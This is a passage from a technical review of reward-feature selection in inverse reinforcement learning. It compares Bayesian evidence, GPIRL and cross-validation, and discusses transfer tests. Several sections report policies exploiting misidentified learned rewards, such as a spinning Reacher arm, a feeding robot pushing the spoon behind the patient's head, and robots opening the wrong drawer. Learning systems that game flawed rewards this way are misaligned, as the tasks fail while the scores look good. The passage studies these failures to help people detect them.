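Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward expected from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\eta$ sets how consistently the demonstrator picks good actions.

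An MCMC algorithm then proposes one change at a time: whether an atomic feature is in use, whether a conjunction contains it, whether it is negated, or the value of a weight. It also proposes new conjunctions with weights drawn from the prior. The algorithm always accepts a proposal that makes the demonstrations more probable, and accepts one that makes them half as probable half the time. Most random weights on an unnecessary feature make the fit worse, so the algorithm rarely adds one. With 31 atomic features and four conjunctions, one pass through these changes can require solving about 300 planning problems.

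Choi and Kim first tested their method on objectworld, a grid containing coloured objects. The reward was +1 near both colour 1 and colour 2, −2 near colour 1 but not colour 2, and 0 elsewhere. The method had less regret than FIRL and found four features, while FIRL found 21. Their method matched the Gaussian process method described below when the demonstrations were optimal, and did better than both other methods when the demonstrator sometimes acted at random. Choi and Kim suspect that their likelihood handles noise better, so this advantage may have little to do with the prior on features.

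The published weights show what a small feature set can hide:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Near colour 1 and near colour 2 | 8.61 |
| Near colour 1, not near colour 2 | −11.53 |
| Near colour 1, not near colour 2, within 9 cells of colour 3 | −7.29 |
| Not within 9 cells of colour 3 | 0.51 |

Colour 3 has no effect on the true reward, but appears in two of the four features. Within nine cells of a colour 3 object, the penalty for bad places is 2.2 times the reward for good ones, close to the true ratio of 2. Further away, the ratio is only 1.3. If most of the training grid was near colour 3, the demonstrations would have contained little evidence of this mistake, but the mistake would matter in a world with few colour 3 objects.

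On a simulated highway, where the demonstrator drove fast except near police vehicles, the method again did better than FIRL and slightly worse than the Gaussian process. The last test used 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis on a network of 20,531 road segments. The scores below, from five-fold cross-validation, are the percentage of turns predicted correctly and the percentage of distance on the correct roads, with standard errors.

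| Method | Turns | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06 ± 0.14 | 32.91 ± 0.21 |
| Weights based on feature counts | 83.79 ± 0.21 | 43.42 ± 0.23 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, all atomic features | 80.27 ± 0.67 | 42.80 ± 1.07 |
| Bayesian IRL (best single reward), all atomic features | 84.97 ± 0.58 | 46.87 ± 0.92 |
| Choi and Kim's features (posterior mean) | 86.28 ± 0.18 | 48.70 ± 0.70 |

The constructed features improved route prediction by 1.8 points over Bayesian IRL with the atomic features, which is suggestive given the standard errors. The two methods that used the same atomic features differed by 4.1 points, so the algorithm mattered more than the features.

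The nine learned features include a heavy penalty for hard left turns and smaller ones for highways and for roads with limits above 40 mph. Choi and Kim attribute the penalties on fast roads to short trips, which averaged 2.27 miles. If they are right, these penalties partly reflect trip length and could give misleading predictions for longer trips, such as a drive to the airport.

The method comes close to using evidence. In the long run, the share of time that the algorithm spends on a feature set is proportional to the set's evidence times its prior probability. Comparing these shares, adjusted for the priors, would give the relative evidence for two sets. Choi and Kim report only the average reward and the most probable sample, so readers can't tell whether the winning set was far ahead of the others or nearly tied with many of them. The method also can't propose a fact that the designer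 never listed, which is why *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* (2017) describes this kind of approach as feature selection rather than feature learning.

### Relevance weights in a Gaussian process

The Gaussian process method is GPIRL, from Levine, Popović and Koltun's 2011 paper. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. In GPIRL, the inputs are a state's features and the output is its reward. A kernel defines similarity by giving the covariance between the rewards of two states with features $x$ and $x'$:

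$$k(x,x')=\beta\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j\lambda_j(x_j-x'_j)^2\right)$$

The relevance weight $\lambda_j$ controls how quickly the reward can change with feature $j$. If $\lambda_j$ is zero, states that differ only in that feature must have the same reward, so the feature no longer affects the reward. Unlike a weight in a linear reward, $\lambda_j$ doesn't show whether the demonstrator likes or dislikes the feature.

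Levine and colleagues choose a limited set of states, let $u$ be the rewards there, and use the kernel to fill in the rewards $r$ everywhere else. The algorithm then maximises, up to a constant,

$$\ln P(D\mid r)-\tfrac{1}{2}u^\top K^{-1}u-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln|K|+\ln P(\lambda,\beta)$$

where $K$ is the covariance matrix of $u$. The first term is the maximum entropy likelihood. The second penalises rewards that fit the kernel poorly, and the third penalises kernels that allow very varied rewards. The last is a prior that favours small relevance weights.

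In ordinary Gaussian process regression, where $u$ consists of measurements, the second and third terms are the log evidence for the kernel. In IRL nobody observes the rewards, so computing the evidence would require averaging over $u$. GPIRL instead picks the single best $u$ along with the relevance weights. *Deep Gaussian Processes* (2012) argues that point estimates of this kind rule out model selection because they give no estimate of the evidence.

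In GPIRL with a single state, the prior density of a zero reward is $1/\sqrt{2\pi\beta}$, which goes to infinity as $\beta$ approaches zero. Without further restrictions, GPIRL would therefore give its best score to a reward of zero everywhere. Evidence can't grow without limit because it is an average of likelihoods, which never exceeds the largest one. To prevent the problem in GPIRL, Levine and colleagues add noise to the feature values and penalize states whose rewards are nearly copies of each other. They also chose the form of the sparsity penalty because it gave the best results, so the relevance weights depend partly on these choices.

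The experiments measured regret in the training environment and in four new random ones. On a 32 by 32 objectworld, GPIRL did as well as the true reward with 16 or more short demonstrations, even as irrelevant colours were added. On the highway with police vehicles, it was only modestly better than the other methods in the training environments when the features were discrete, but much better in the new ones. Demonstrations by human drivers led to similar results.

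These transfer results show that GPIRL captured something the other methods missed, but they don't isolate the effect of the relevance weights. One of those methods, maximum entropy IRL with an L1-type penalty, can discard features but can't express "fast is bad only near police" as a weighted sum of the listed features. Levine and colleagues say they deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards, and they expect ordinary maximum entropy IRL to do about as well when good linear features are available. Testing a version of GPIRL with equal relevance weights would have shown how much feature selection contributed.

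Later Gaussian process methods come closer to using Bayesian evidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) approximately averages over the model's hidden layers and maximises a lower bound on the evidence, which, according to the paper, balances the model's complexity automatically. However, this method trains one flexible reward and doesn't compare feature sets.

### Evidence in applied work

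Few published IRL studies appear to use Bayesian evidence to choose reward features. Studies of animal behaviour sometimes use BIC to choose the number of intentions, meaning separate reward functions that an animal switches between. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) plots BIC against the number of intentions for mice. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) chose three intentions because the maze task suggested three and the test log-likelihood levelled off from four.

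The closest example comes from research on where people in Stockholm choose to live. *Choice modelling with Gaussian processes in the social sciences* compares sets of personal and neighbourhood features by approximate evidence and by BIC. Each move is a single choice, so evaluating the likelihood doesn't involve planning, which probably explains why evidence is more practical there.

*An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs* proposes using BIC, Akaike's criterion or Bayes factors, which are ratios of evidence, to compare the costs that people might minimise when they move. It also points out that any movement is optimal for some cost, such as the deviation from that movement. Evidence does not protect against a feature like this. Lotfi and colleagues note that a prior concentrated on an overfitted solution gets high evidence, because it predicts the training data and almost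 nothing else. A designer who invents features after studying the demonstrations is partly building such a prior.

### Evidence as a series of predictions

The chain rule of probability connects evidence to cross-validation. For demonstrations $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$,

$$\ln p(D\mid M)=\sum_{i=1}^n\ln p(\xi_i\mid\xi_1,\dots,\xi_{i-1},M)$$

Each term in the log evidence scores how well the model predicts one demonstration after learning from the earlier ones. If the order of the demonstrations carries no information, the total is the same for any order. Fong and Holmes use this to prove that the log evidence equals a sum of cross-validation scores, one for each possible size of the held-out set. Each score is an average over every way of choosing a held-out set of that size.

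The sum includes predictions made with almost no training data, and the prediction of the first demonstration depends entirely on the prior. Fong and Holmes calculate that 10% of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. They propose leaving out the early terms. When they set aside at least 10 of their 100 points for training, the straight line scored highest under all three priors, including the one that had favored the constant.

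Lotfi and colleagues argue that evidence is the wrong measure for someone who wants to predict, because it measures how well the prior predicts the data, not how well the fitted model will predict new data. In one of their examples, the true curve is a sum of waves with nine frequencies. A model with all nine predicts better than a model with three after about 50 data points, but the smaller model has higher evidence until there are 297, because the larger model's poor early predictions still lower its evidence. Giving the higher frequencies a narrower prior, as in the process that generated the data, fixes the problem.

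They also compared 25 image-recognition networks, using a Laplace approximation. With a narrow prior, networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate. With a wide prior the relationship reversed, although the prior's width had little effect on accuracy. Their remedy, similar to Fong and Holmes's, is to condition on most of the data and score only the later predictions. Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, shows that this can also fail when data are scarce, if the class with the more suitable prior fits worse in the end.

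If the true class is on the list, evidence selects it given enough data, while Akaike's rule still lets some useless features through. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) points to theorems that link high evidence to good predictions on new data, but calls the debate "far from concluded". For choosing reward features, evidence is most useful when the designer has too few demonstrations to hold any out and has good reasons for the prior. With plenty of demonstrations, held-out likelihood measures prediction more directly.

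### Flat directions

The chain rule also shows that the evidence doesn't depend on weights that have no effect on behaviour in the demonstration environments, because every term is a prediction of behaviour in those environments.

To see this, split the weights into a part $a$ that affects the predictions and a part $c$ that moves along the flat directions. If the prior treats the two as independent,

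$$p(a,c\mid D)\propto p(D\mid a)\,p(a)\,p(c)$$

Summing over $a$ leaves $p(c\mid D)=p(c)$, so the posterior along the flat directions equals the prior, however many demonstrations there are. If the prior links $c$ to $a$, learning about $a$ can shift beliefs about $c$, but only through the link the designer assumed.

A flat direction also adds no penalty, because its curvature is zero and $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+0)=0$. Two feature sets that differ only by a flat direction therefore have the same evidence, provided they have the same prior on $a$. BIC, like Akaike's rule, would select the shorter list. In the two-city example, evidence from the first city alone would not show whether lane count or speed limit is the better guide to the second.

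Choi and Kim's 2011 experiments show how much the prior can affect the learned weights when the data are weak. On a 24 by 24 grid with 36 features, they drew the true weights from a normal distribution and found the most probable reward under two priors. The learned weights were 4.45 away from the true ones with a uniform prior and 0.83 away with the true normal prior, but the regret was almost the same, at 0.13 and 0.16 respectively. Setting every weight to zero would have given a typical distance of about 1.9, so the weights learned with the uniform prior produced good behaviour despite being further from the true ones than all zeros would be.

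Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) prove a related result for their Bayesian IRL method in *KD-BIRL*. The posterior narrows to an equivalence class of rewards around the true one, rather than to the true reward itself.

A full posterior at least shows this, because a designer can compare its width with the prior's in each direction. For the laptop and the person, with a prior standard deviation of 1, 100 demonstrations reduce the standard deviation to 0.07 in the direction of raising both weights together, but only to 0.58 in the direction of raising one while lowering the other. In a direction where the likelihood is exactly flat, it would stay at 1.

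## Why can cross-validation pass a misidentified reward?

Cross-validation scores how well a reward predicts behaviour, so two rewards that predict the same behaviour on the held-out data get the same score, even if they would send a robot down different streets in another town. The designer can't tell from that score that a weight is undetermined, but could tell from a posterior that is still as wide as its prior.

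### Two cities

Suppose a designer records how drivers in city A choose between two routes, and uses two features, travel time and number of hills. In city A the slower route is always the hillier one. On a typical trip it takes 4 minutes longer and has 2 more hills, and on other trips both differences grow or shrink in the same proportion. If each minute costs $w_t$ and each hill costs $w_h$, maximum entropy IRL gives the faster route on the typical trip a probability of

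$$P(\text{faster}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(4w_t+2w_h))}$$

Any weights with $4w_t+2w_h=2$ make this 88%. The designer then uses the reward in city B, where the faster route still saves 4 minutes but has 3 more hills than the slower one. The last column assumes that drivers care only about time.

| Cost per minute | Cost per hill | City A: faster route | City B: faster route | City A: NLL | City B: NLL |
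|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 1 | 88% | 5% | 0.37 | 2.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 88% | 38% | 0.37 | 0.91 |

In city A the three rewards tie on every trip, because doubling both differences doubles the reward gap under all of them. Holding out different drivers, dates or districts doesn't break the tie, and neither would adding more trips from city A. In city B, a navigation system that minimises hills would add 4 minutes to every trip.

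If the weights can be negative, the city A data are compatible with any probability for the faster route in city B. For example, a cost of 1 per minute and −1 per hill also fits city A perfectly, and gives that route a probability of 99.9%.

Preferring fewer features or penalizing weights can narrow down the rewards in the table, but the resulting choice doesn't come from the drivers' behavior. A preference for fewer features rules out the third reward but can't decide between the first two, which have one feature each. It might also rule out the true reward, since many drivers dislike both delays and hills. An L1 penalty selects time because its weight is 0.5, compared with 1 for hills. If the designer had measured time in hours, the same weight would be 30 and the penalty would select hills. With time in minutes, a penalty on squared weights gives 0.4 per minute and 0.2 per hill, and a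 fourth prediction for city B, 73%.

The curvature matrix would reveal this flat direction before any fitting. Held-out likelihood can't, because it has the same value all along it.

### Three robots that passed their tests

The two-city example is artificial, but something similar happens with learned rewards in simulated robots. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies rewards learned from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A simulated user says which trajectory in each pair is better, and a neural network learns a reward from the answers. Training uses the same formula that FERL uses to rank pairs of states, but applies it to the total rewards of the two trajectories.

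The tasks were moving a robot arm's tip to a target (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching a patient's itch. The researchers made trajectories of varying quality by mixing random actions into an expert policy. They trained the reward on 52,326 pairs and tested it on pairs from separate trajectories. They then used reinforcement learning to train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

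| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned score of the first policy | Learned score of the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns rule out a failure of the optimiser, because in each task the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the policy that succeeded at the task.

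The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the feeding task, the network relied on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them, which was what mattered. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the face from the front, where the two are correlated, so the trained robot pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

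More data raised success in the feeding task from 6% with 780 pairs to 60% with 52,326, but it hardly helped in the scratching task. In Reacher, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6% while the policy's average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

Tien and colleagues chose these tasks because they show the problem, so the results are weak evidence of how common it is. In HalfCheetah, a running task where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was misidentified only with the smallest data set.

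### Extra features, missing features and accuracy

The Reacher network received the arm's joint angles and angular velocities, neither of which affects the true reward. In the training data, high velocity went with slightly higher reward, and the network gave it a small positive weight. This weight is harmless at ordinary speeds, but when the arm spins, its velocity goes far outside the usual range and the small weight produces a large predicted reward. When the researchers removed these distractor features a few at a time, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed, while validation accuracy improved only slightly.

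Deleting distractors did not help with feeding, because the signed difference is one of the features that the true reward depends on, and the network used it in the wrong form.

Missing features did even more harm. When the reward network's inputs excluded the food, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spill the contents on the way, and success fell from 97% to 4%. (The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, apparently because the network was larger.) A policy trained on the true reward with the food hidden still succeeded 99% of the time. The robot could therefore feed the patient without information about the food, but the reward network needed that information to learn the goal of the task.

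The itch-scratching task shows that the right raw measurements may not be enough. The network received positions, forces and the previous moment's contact point, which together were sufficient to work out whether a scratch had occurred. It still failed, even with more data and with larger networks. Performance improved dramatically only after the researchers added one feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch.

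Validation accuracy often failed to rank the candidate reward models correctly. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% that were trained on less data. To find out why, the study used EPIC to measure each learned reward's distance from the true reward, once on the data used to learn the reward and once on the states reached during policy training. EPIC ignores differences between reward functions that come only from rescaling or potential shaping.

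| Learned reward | Distance on reward-learning data | Distance during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate comparisons | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy comparisons | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

In both comparisons, the reward that was closer to the true reward on the learning data was further from it in the states the policy visited. The differences are modest, and the noise comparison averages only three runs. The hidden-food reward, by contrast, was already far from the true reward on the learning data, at a distance of 0.684. A missing feature can therefore produce a large distance on the original data, but a designer can't measure that distance because they don't have the true reward.

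### A fault inside the average

An average can also hide a fault that is present in the test data. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Robometer in *CriticHack*. Robometer is a ready-made model that scores a robot's performance from camera images and an instruction. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At the start, it succeeded in 17% of attempts, opened the wrong drawer in 14%, and failed otherwise in the rest.

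They measured how often Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The result, 0.850, looks good. But this number is a weighted average of two comparisons:

$$A_{\text{all failures}}=\lambda A_{\text{wrong drawer}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{other failures}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wrong drawer's share of all failures, here about 17%. Robometer separated successes from the other failures more than 90% of the time. Against wrong-drawer attempts it managed 0.539, little better than a coin toss.

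Policy training then increased successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. According to Luo and colleagues, light optimisation makes an outcome more common whenever its average score exceeds the average over everything the policy currently does. Successes scored 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, against an overall average of 0.32, so both became more common. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24%, compared with 10% after training on the true success signal.

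Held-out likelihood is also an average. If 1 trip in 100 in city A resembled the trip in city B, and drivers cared only about time, the hills-only reward would lose 2.3 nats on each such trip but an average of only 0.023 nats across all trips. A held-out set of 100 trips would have a 37% chance of containing no such trips.

### What a low test error guarantees

A designer can in principle avoid these problems by making the test error small enough, but the required error is usually far too small to reach, according to *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines the error as the average gap between the learned and true rewards over a data distribution $D$ of states and actions, as a fraction of the true reward's range. It scales regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

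If $D$ gives every state-action pair some probability, there is an error level $\epsilon$ low enough to keep regret below any chosen limit $L$. It is sufficient that

$$\epsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{range}\,J}{\mathrm{range}\,R}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L$$

where $\mathrm{range}\,R$ is the range of the true reward and $\mathrm{range}\,J$ is the gap in expected total reward between the best and worst policies. The troublesome term is the minimum, the probability of the rarest state-action pair. An error confined to that pair hardly affects the average, however large it is.

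With 10,000 state-action pairs, perfectly even coverage and a regret limit of 0.1, the bound requires an average error below about 0.000007 of the reward's range, because $(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{range}\,J$ can't exceed $\mathrm{range}\,R$. The bound can't be loosened by more than a factor of $\sqrt2$. In a post about the paper, Lukas Fluri calls this guarantee "rather useless in practice".

The negative result is that, for a fixed error level $\epsilon$, a learned reward can have an error below $\epsilon$ and still make a bad policy optimal. Such a reward exists if the state-action pairs the policy visits together make up less than $\epsilon$ of the data.

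The proof constructs such a reward. For example, a policy might pull on to the hard shoulder immediately and drive there for the whole trip, and its state-action pairs might make up 0.1% of the data. The constructed reward gives those pairs the highest reward that occurs anywhere and matches the true reward everywhere else. Its average error is at most 0.1%, but the hard-shoulder policy earns the maximum at every step, so no policy can earn more.

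Collecting better data may not help, because if 100 bad policies share no state-action pairs, the pairs visited by at least one of them make up at most 1% of the data, whatever the data distribution. Fluri and colleagues also prove versions of the negative result for optimisation with a penalty for deviating from a reference policy.

These worst-case results show that a dangerous reward with a low error exists, but not whether a learning algorithm would find it. The size of the reward class matters because the construction needs a reward that is right everywhere except on the hard shoulder. A neural network can come close to that, and so can a reward with a separate weight for every road segment. A weighted sum of speed, lane and following distance usually can't, because changing its weights also changes the reward on ordinary roads. So a short feature list gives some protection against this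 failure, but it is more likely to leave out a feature that matters.

The effect of a reward error also depends on the optimiser. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps. It shows theoretically that reward errors on outputs that are unlikely under the initial policy have a negligible effect on the outcome. Training that starts from a policy that imitates good drivers may therefore never discover the hard shoulder, while a planner that searches all possible routes will.

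### How well exact IRL is protected

Neither Tien and colleagues' experiments nor Fluri and colleagues' main theorems cover maximum entropy IRL from demonstrations, which has a safeguard that learning from comparisons lacks. The formula for comparisons is the maximum entropy formula with only two trajectories in the normaliser, so if no pair in the data includes a spinning arm, nothing in the likelihood limits the reward for spinning. The exact normaliser in IRL includes every trajectory the arm could have followed, including spinning.

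This gives a useful inequality. Suppose the set of trajectories is discrete, the environment has no chance events, and all trips share a start and a destination. The normaliser is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them. For every possible trajectory $\xi'$, then,

$$\mathrm{NLL}=\ln Z(w)-\bar R_{\text{demo}}\;\ge\;R(\xi')-\bar R_{\text{demo}}$$

where $R$ is the learned reward and $\bar R_{\text{demo}}$ is its average over the demonstrations being scored. If the NLL is 3 nats, no trajectory in that environment can outscore the average demonstration by more than 3. The spinning Reacher arm scored 41.6 above the policy that did the task properly. Had demonstrations like that policy's been scored with an exact normaliser, their NLL would have been roughly 42 or more, and no designer would have accepted the reward.

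The inequality limits the learned reward only, so exact IRL would not object to the tailgating car in the speed-only example.

The protection is also weaker for a planner that always takes the top-scoring route than for a policy that chooses routes at random in proportion to their exponentiated rewards. If 100 sensible routes have equal scores and one terrible route scores 0.1 higher, the model chooses the terrible route only about 1% of the time, while the planner always chooses it. Including that route in the normaliser therefore lowers the log-likelihood of each demonstration by just 0.011 nats. Given enough demonstrations, fitting would push the terrible route's score down, provided some feature distinguishes it from the rest.

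Most robots move through continuous space, where the normaliser has to be approximated. The quadratic approximation in the lane-change studies compares a demonstration only with trajectories close to it, and another method listed in *Diversity in Action* (2020) compares it only with the other demonstrations. Some sampling methods also draw trajectories from near the demonstrations, as Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) note in *Guided Cost Learning*. The terrible route is then missing from the comparison, so it could score 100 above the demonstrations without changing the likelihood. A held-out test that uses the same kind of samples would not detect this.

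Finn and colleagues had a related problem: with small batches of samples, their objective often became unbounded unless they added the demonstrations to the samples. Presumably the fit could keep raising the reward of the demonstrated trajectories without increasing the estimated normaliser. Their method keeps improving a policy for the current reward during learning and draws samples from it. If the reward gives some strange behaviour a high score, the policy tends to move towards that behaviour, which is then counted in the normaliser, and the next update lowers its reward. This works only for behaviour that the policy finds. According to *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, approximate methods can wrongly leave a good score on regions that the sampler never reaches.

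Even a perfect normaliser covers only the training environment. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a task in which a point must travel to the centre of a square. A flexible reward, fitted to four demonstrations by maximum entropy IRL, was high near the demonstrated paths but gave no useful guidance elsewhere. This reward was enough to reproduce the demonstrations, but not to guide a policy that started in another corner. A reward whose only feature was distance to the centre could not have failed in this way.

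### Four causes

Researchers often discuss these failures together as spurious correlation or overfitting. It helps to separate the causes, because they respond differently to more data.

| Cause | What happens | Effect of more demonstrations from the same environments |
|---|---|---|
| Flat direction | Different weights predict exactly the same behaviour | None |
| Spurious correlate | A feature the demonstrator ignores nearly always varies with one that matters | Helps, through the exceptions |
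| Omitted feature | Listed features stand in for something that isn't listed | Makes the wrong weights more certain |
| Optimisation off the data | The optimiser finds behaviour that the fit never compared with the demonstrations | Helps only if the new comparisons include that behaviour |

In city A, time and hills are exactly proportional, so the reward has a flat direction, meaning that some changes to the two weights leave the predictions unchanged. If 1 trip in 100 broke that proportion and drivers cared only about time, hills would be a spurious correlate, and a few thousand trips would be enough to reveal this. If drivers mind only hills and the map doesn't record them, hills are an omitted feature. The fitted weight on time is then 0.5 per minute, which predicts trips in city A as well as the true reward does.

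In exact IRL, how easily two features can be separated depends on their correlation across all the trajectories the demonstrator could have chosen. Features that coincide on every route drivers took may still be easy to separate if they differ on the routes drivers turned down. Methods that use comparisons or nearby samples consider only the trajectories in the data, so spurious correlates are a bigger danger for them.

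A designer who already knows that a variable is irrelevant can add noise to it and see whether the learned reward changes. Hwang and colleagues did this to check that their masks had worked, but the test can't be used on a feature that nobody listed.

The causes also combine. The Reacher arm's velocity was a spurious correlate with a small weight, which did serious harm only when the optimiser left the training data. Adding the missing comparisons, the natural remedy, may not work. Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled comparisons involving them, and continued training the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the test error was still very low and the policy was still poor. A penalty for leaving the training distribution made performance worse because the policy exploited the penalty too.

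### Does splitting by environment solve the problem?

One could object that the designer of the two-city example used the wrong split. The table at the start of the section shows a gap of more than 2 nats between time and hills when the weights are fitted in city A and scored on drivers in city B. With a gap that large, a few dozen trips would be enough to choose between them.

When several environments are available, a designer should certainly split the data by environment. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) contains a clear case where this would expose a misidentified reward. The task was to pick the odd one out of five foods. A language-based reward model trained on only one category, such as fruit, could learn to reward anything that isn't a fruit, which is always right in that category. In other categories its accuracy was often about 20%, no better than random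 guessing.

But the held-out environment has to break the correlation between features seen in training. A third city where the slower route is again the hillier one would add nothing, whatever its size. Across all the cities, the differences between available routes must span as many independent directions as there are weights. Cities A and B together provide two directions, (4, 2) and (4, −3), which is enough for two weights. With ten features and only one direction per city, the designer would need at least ten cities.

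When the designer can change the environment, one well-chosen change may help more than many random ones. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) put a cup beside a laptop and tried to teach a robot arm to avoid only the laptop. When they moved the arm away, every model they tested learned to avoid the places where both objects stood. When they kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead, one of their models learned something close to the intended feature. FERL, the earlier method of teaching features by traces, couldn't connect the feature to the laptop, so a varied environment helps only if the reward class can represent the difference it reveals. The researchers generated all the traces themselves and have not yet tested whether ordinary users would make such edits.

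As with the Google Maps models that did worse in other regions, a poor score in city B might only mean that drivers there have different preferences. If the feature set includes both time and hills, the penalty determines how the weight is split between them when the model is fitted in city A, so the score in city B partly measures the designer's choice of penalty.

Some correlations hold in every environment where people demonstrate the task. For example, carers in every hospital approach a patient's mouth from the front. A comparison-based reward that used the signed difference between spoon and mouth would therefore pass cross-validation even if the designer held out whole hospitals. The robot would still put the spoon behind the patient's head, but the held-out data would not reveal this fault because no carer does that.

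*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces three small grid tasks with this property. An agent has to reach a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples as the agent moves and calms when it stops. In trajectories that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water is a reliable sign of success. But an agent that optimises for calm water can stop anywhere. The training and test environments are the same, so splitting the data by environment cannot reveal this error.

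The benchmark also includes three tasks where the environment does change. In one, an agent has to fetch a key that is usually yellow in training but can be any colour in the test. Only 90% of the training environments follow the misleading pattern. Even so, in most of the tasks, standard preference learning picked up the real goal with some random seeds and the spurious one with others, so a designer who trains and tests only once could get either result.

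A fault can also depend on details of the environment that a designer is unlikely to think of varying. Luo and colleagues had a robot stack a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby, in three arrangements. Robometer tended to give higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two positions. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% when a similar-looking decoy was in that position. With the two cubes swapped, the same training reduced wrong stacks from 18% to zero and raised success to 88%. A designer who had held out only the swapped arrangement would have had good reason to trust the reward.

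## What does performance in changed environments reveal?

Luo and colleagues found the fault in their stacking reward by training a robot on it and watching which cube the robot picked up. A transfer test deliberately checks a reward this way, in an environment that differs from the ones used to fit it. If the optimised policy behaves badly there and the optimiser worked properly, the reward is wrong. Good behaviour is weaker evidence because it supports the reward only for the tested environments and others that resemble them in a particular way.

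### Running the test

The designer first fits a reward to the same demonstrations using each candidate feature set, then freezes the weights. Next, the designer picks an environment not used in the fitting, computes the features there, and optimises a new policy for each learned reward. Finally, the designer judges each policy's behaviour by something other than the learned reward. In a simulator with a known true reward, the natural measure is regret.

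Two reference policies make the results easier to interpret. A policy optimised for the true reward, or for one hand-tuned by an expert, shows what performance is achievable in the new environment. Comparing the results with those of a policy that copies the demonstrator's actions shows whether learning a reward improved performance enough to justify the extra work.

The test doesn't need demonstrations from the new environment, and it can rank rewards differently from held-out likelihood. In city B of the two-city example, the reward that mixes time and hills has a better likelihood score than the hills-only reward (0.91 against 2.69, where lower is better), but a planner using either reward loses 4 minutes per trip. The planner takes the slower route under the mixed reward because the faster route's 3 extra hills subtract 1.5 from the reward, while the 4 minutes saved add only 1.

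### What to change

It helps to change one thing at a time, because different changes expose different errors.

| Change | Example | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | The same road with a new policy or optimiser | High rewards for behaviour that the original policy never tried |
| Layout | A town whose wide roads are slow | Features that varied together in training, or that refer to one place |
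| Dynamics | An icy road, or a robot with heavier legs | Rewards for actions that were useful only because of where they used to lead |
| Goal | A new destination | Rewards for places that happened to be on the way to the old one |

Suppose a driver always takes the second exit at a roundabout because it leads to work. A reward for taking the second exit explains this behaviour as well as a reward for arriving at work does. If roadworks change where the exits lead, they change the dynamics (the probabilities of moving from one state to the next), and only the reward for arriving at work still produces sensible driving.

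When the goal changes, the designer must decide which part of the reward to keep. If a robot arm must put a mug on a different shelf, the designer replaces the destination feature and keeps the weights on the mug's tilt and its distance from a laptop. If the arm then avoids the new shelf, those weights probably reflect something specific to the old shelf.

If every candidate reward leads to the same behaviour in an environment, testing there can't distinguish between them. When a simulator is available, the designer can first optimise a policy for every candidate in many possible environments, then run the expensive real tests in those where the policies differ.

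### Training a fresh policy

The smallest change is to keep the task and replace only the policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) did this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using neural-network rewards learned from comparisons. During reward learning, a policy called the sampler trained on the current reward and produced the behaviour that a simulated user compared. They then froze the reward, trained a new, randomly initialised policy on it, and measured that policy's true reward.

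One experiment in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, varied how long the sampler trained while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. Each setting produced ten learned rewards, and each reward was used to train five fresh policies. Training the sampler longer improved its performance but made the fresh policies worse, so judging the settings by the sampler would have ranked them in the wrong order.

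McKinney and colleagues suspect that the better samplers produced mostly good running, so the comparisons contained little information about the slow, clumsy movements that a new policy starts with. They didn't see the same effect of longer training in a small gridworld, so the effect may depend on the task.

In a second experiment, the researchers ruled out optimiser failure by directly calculating the best policy for each learned reward, allowing for a little randomness. They used a grid with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the true reward favoured staying in one of them. The samplers rarely visited the other room, and some learned rewards had spurious peaks there. Some of the calculated policies earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as its sampler, although the samplers had hardly changed.

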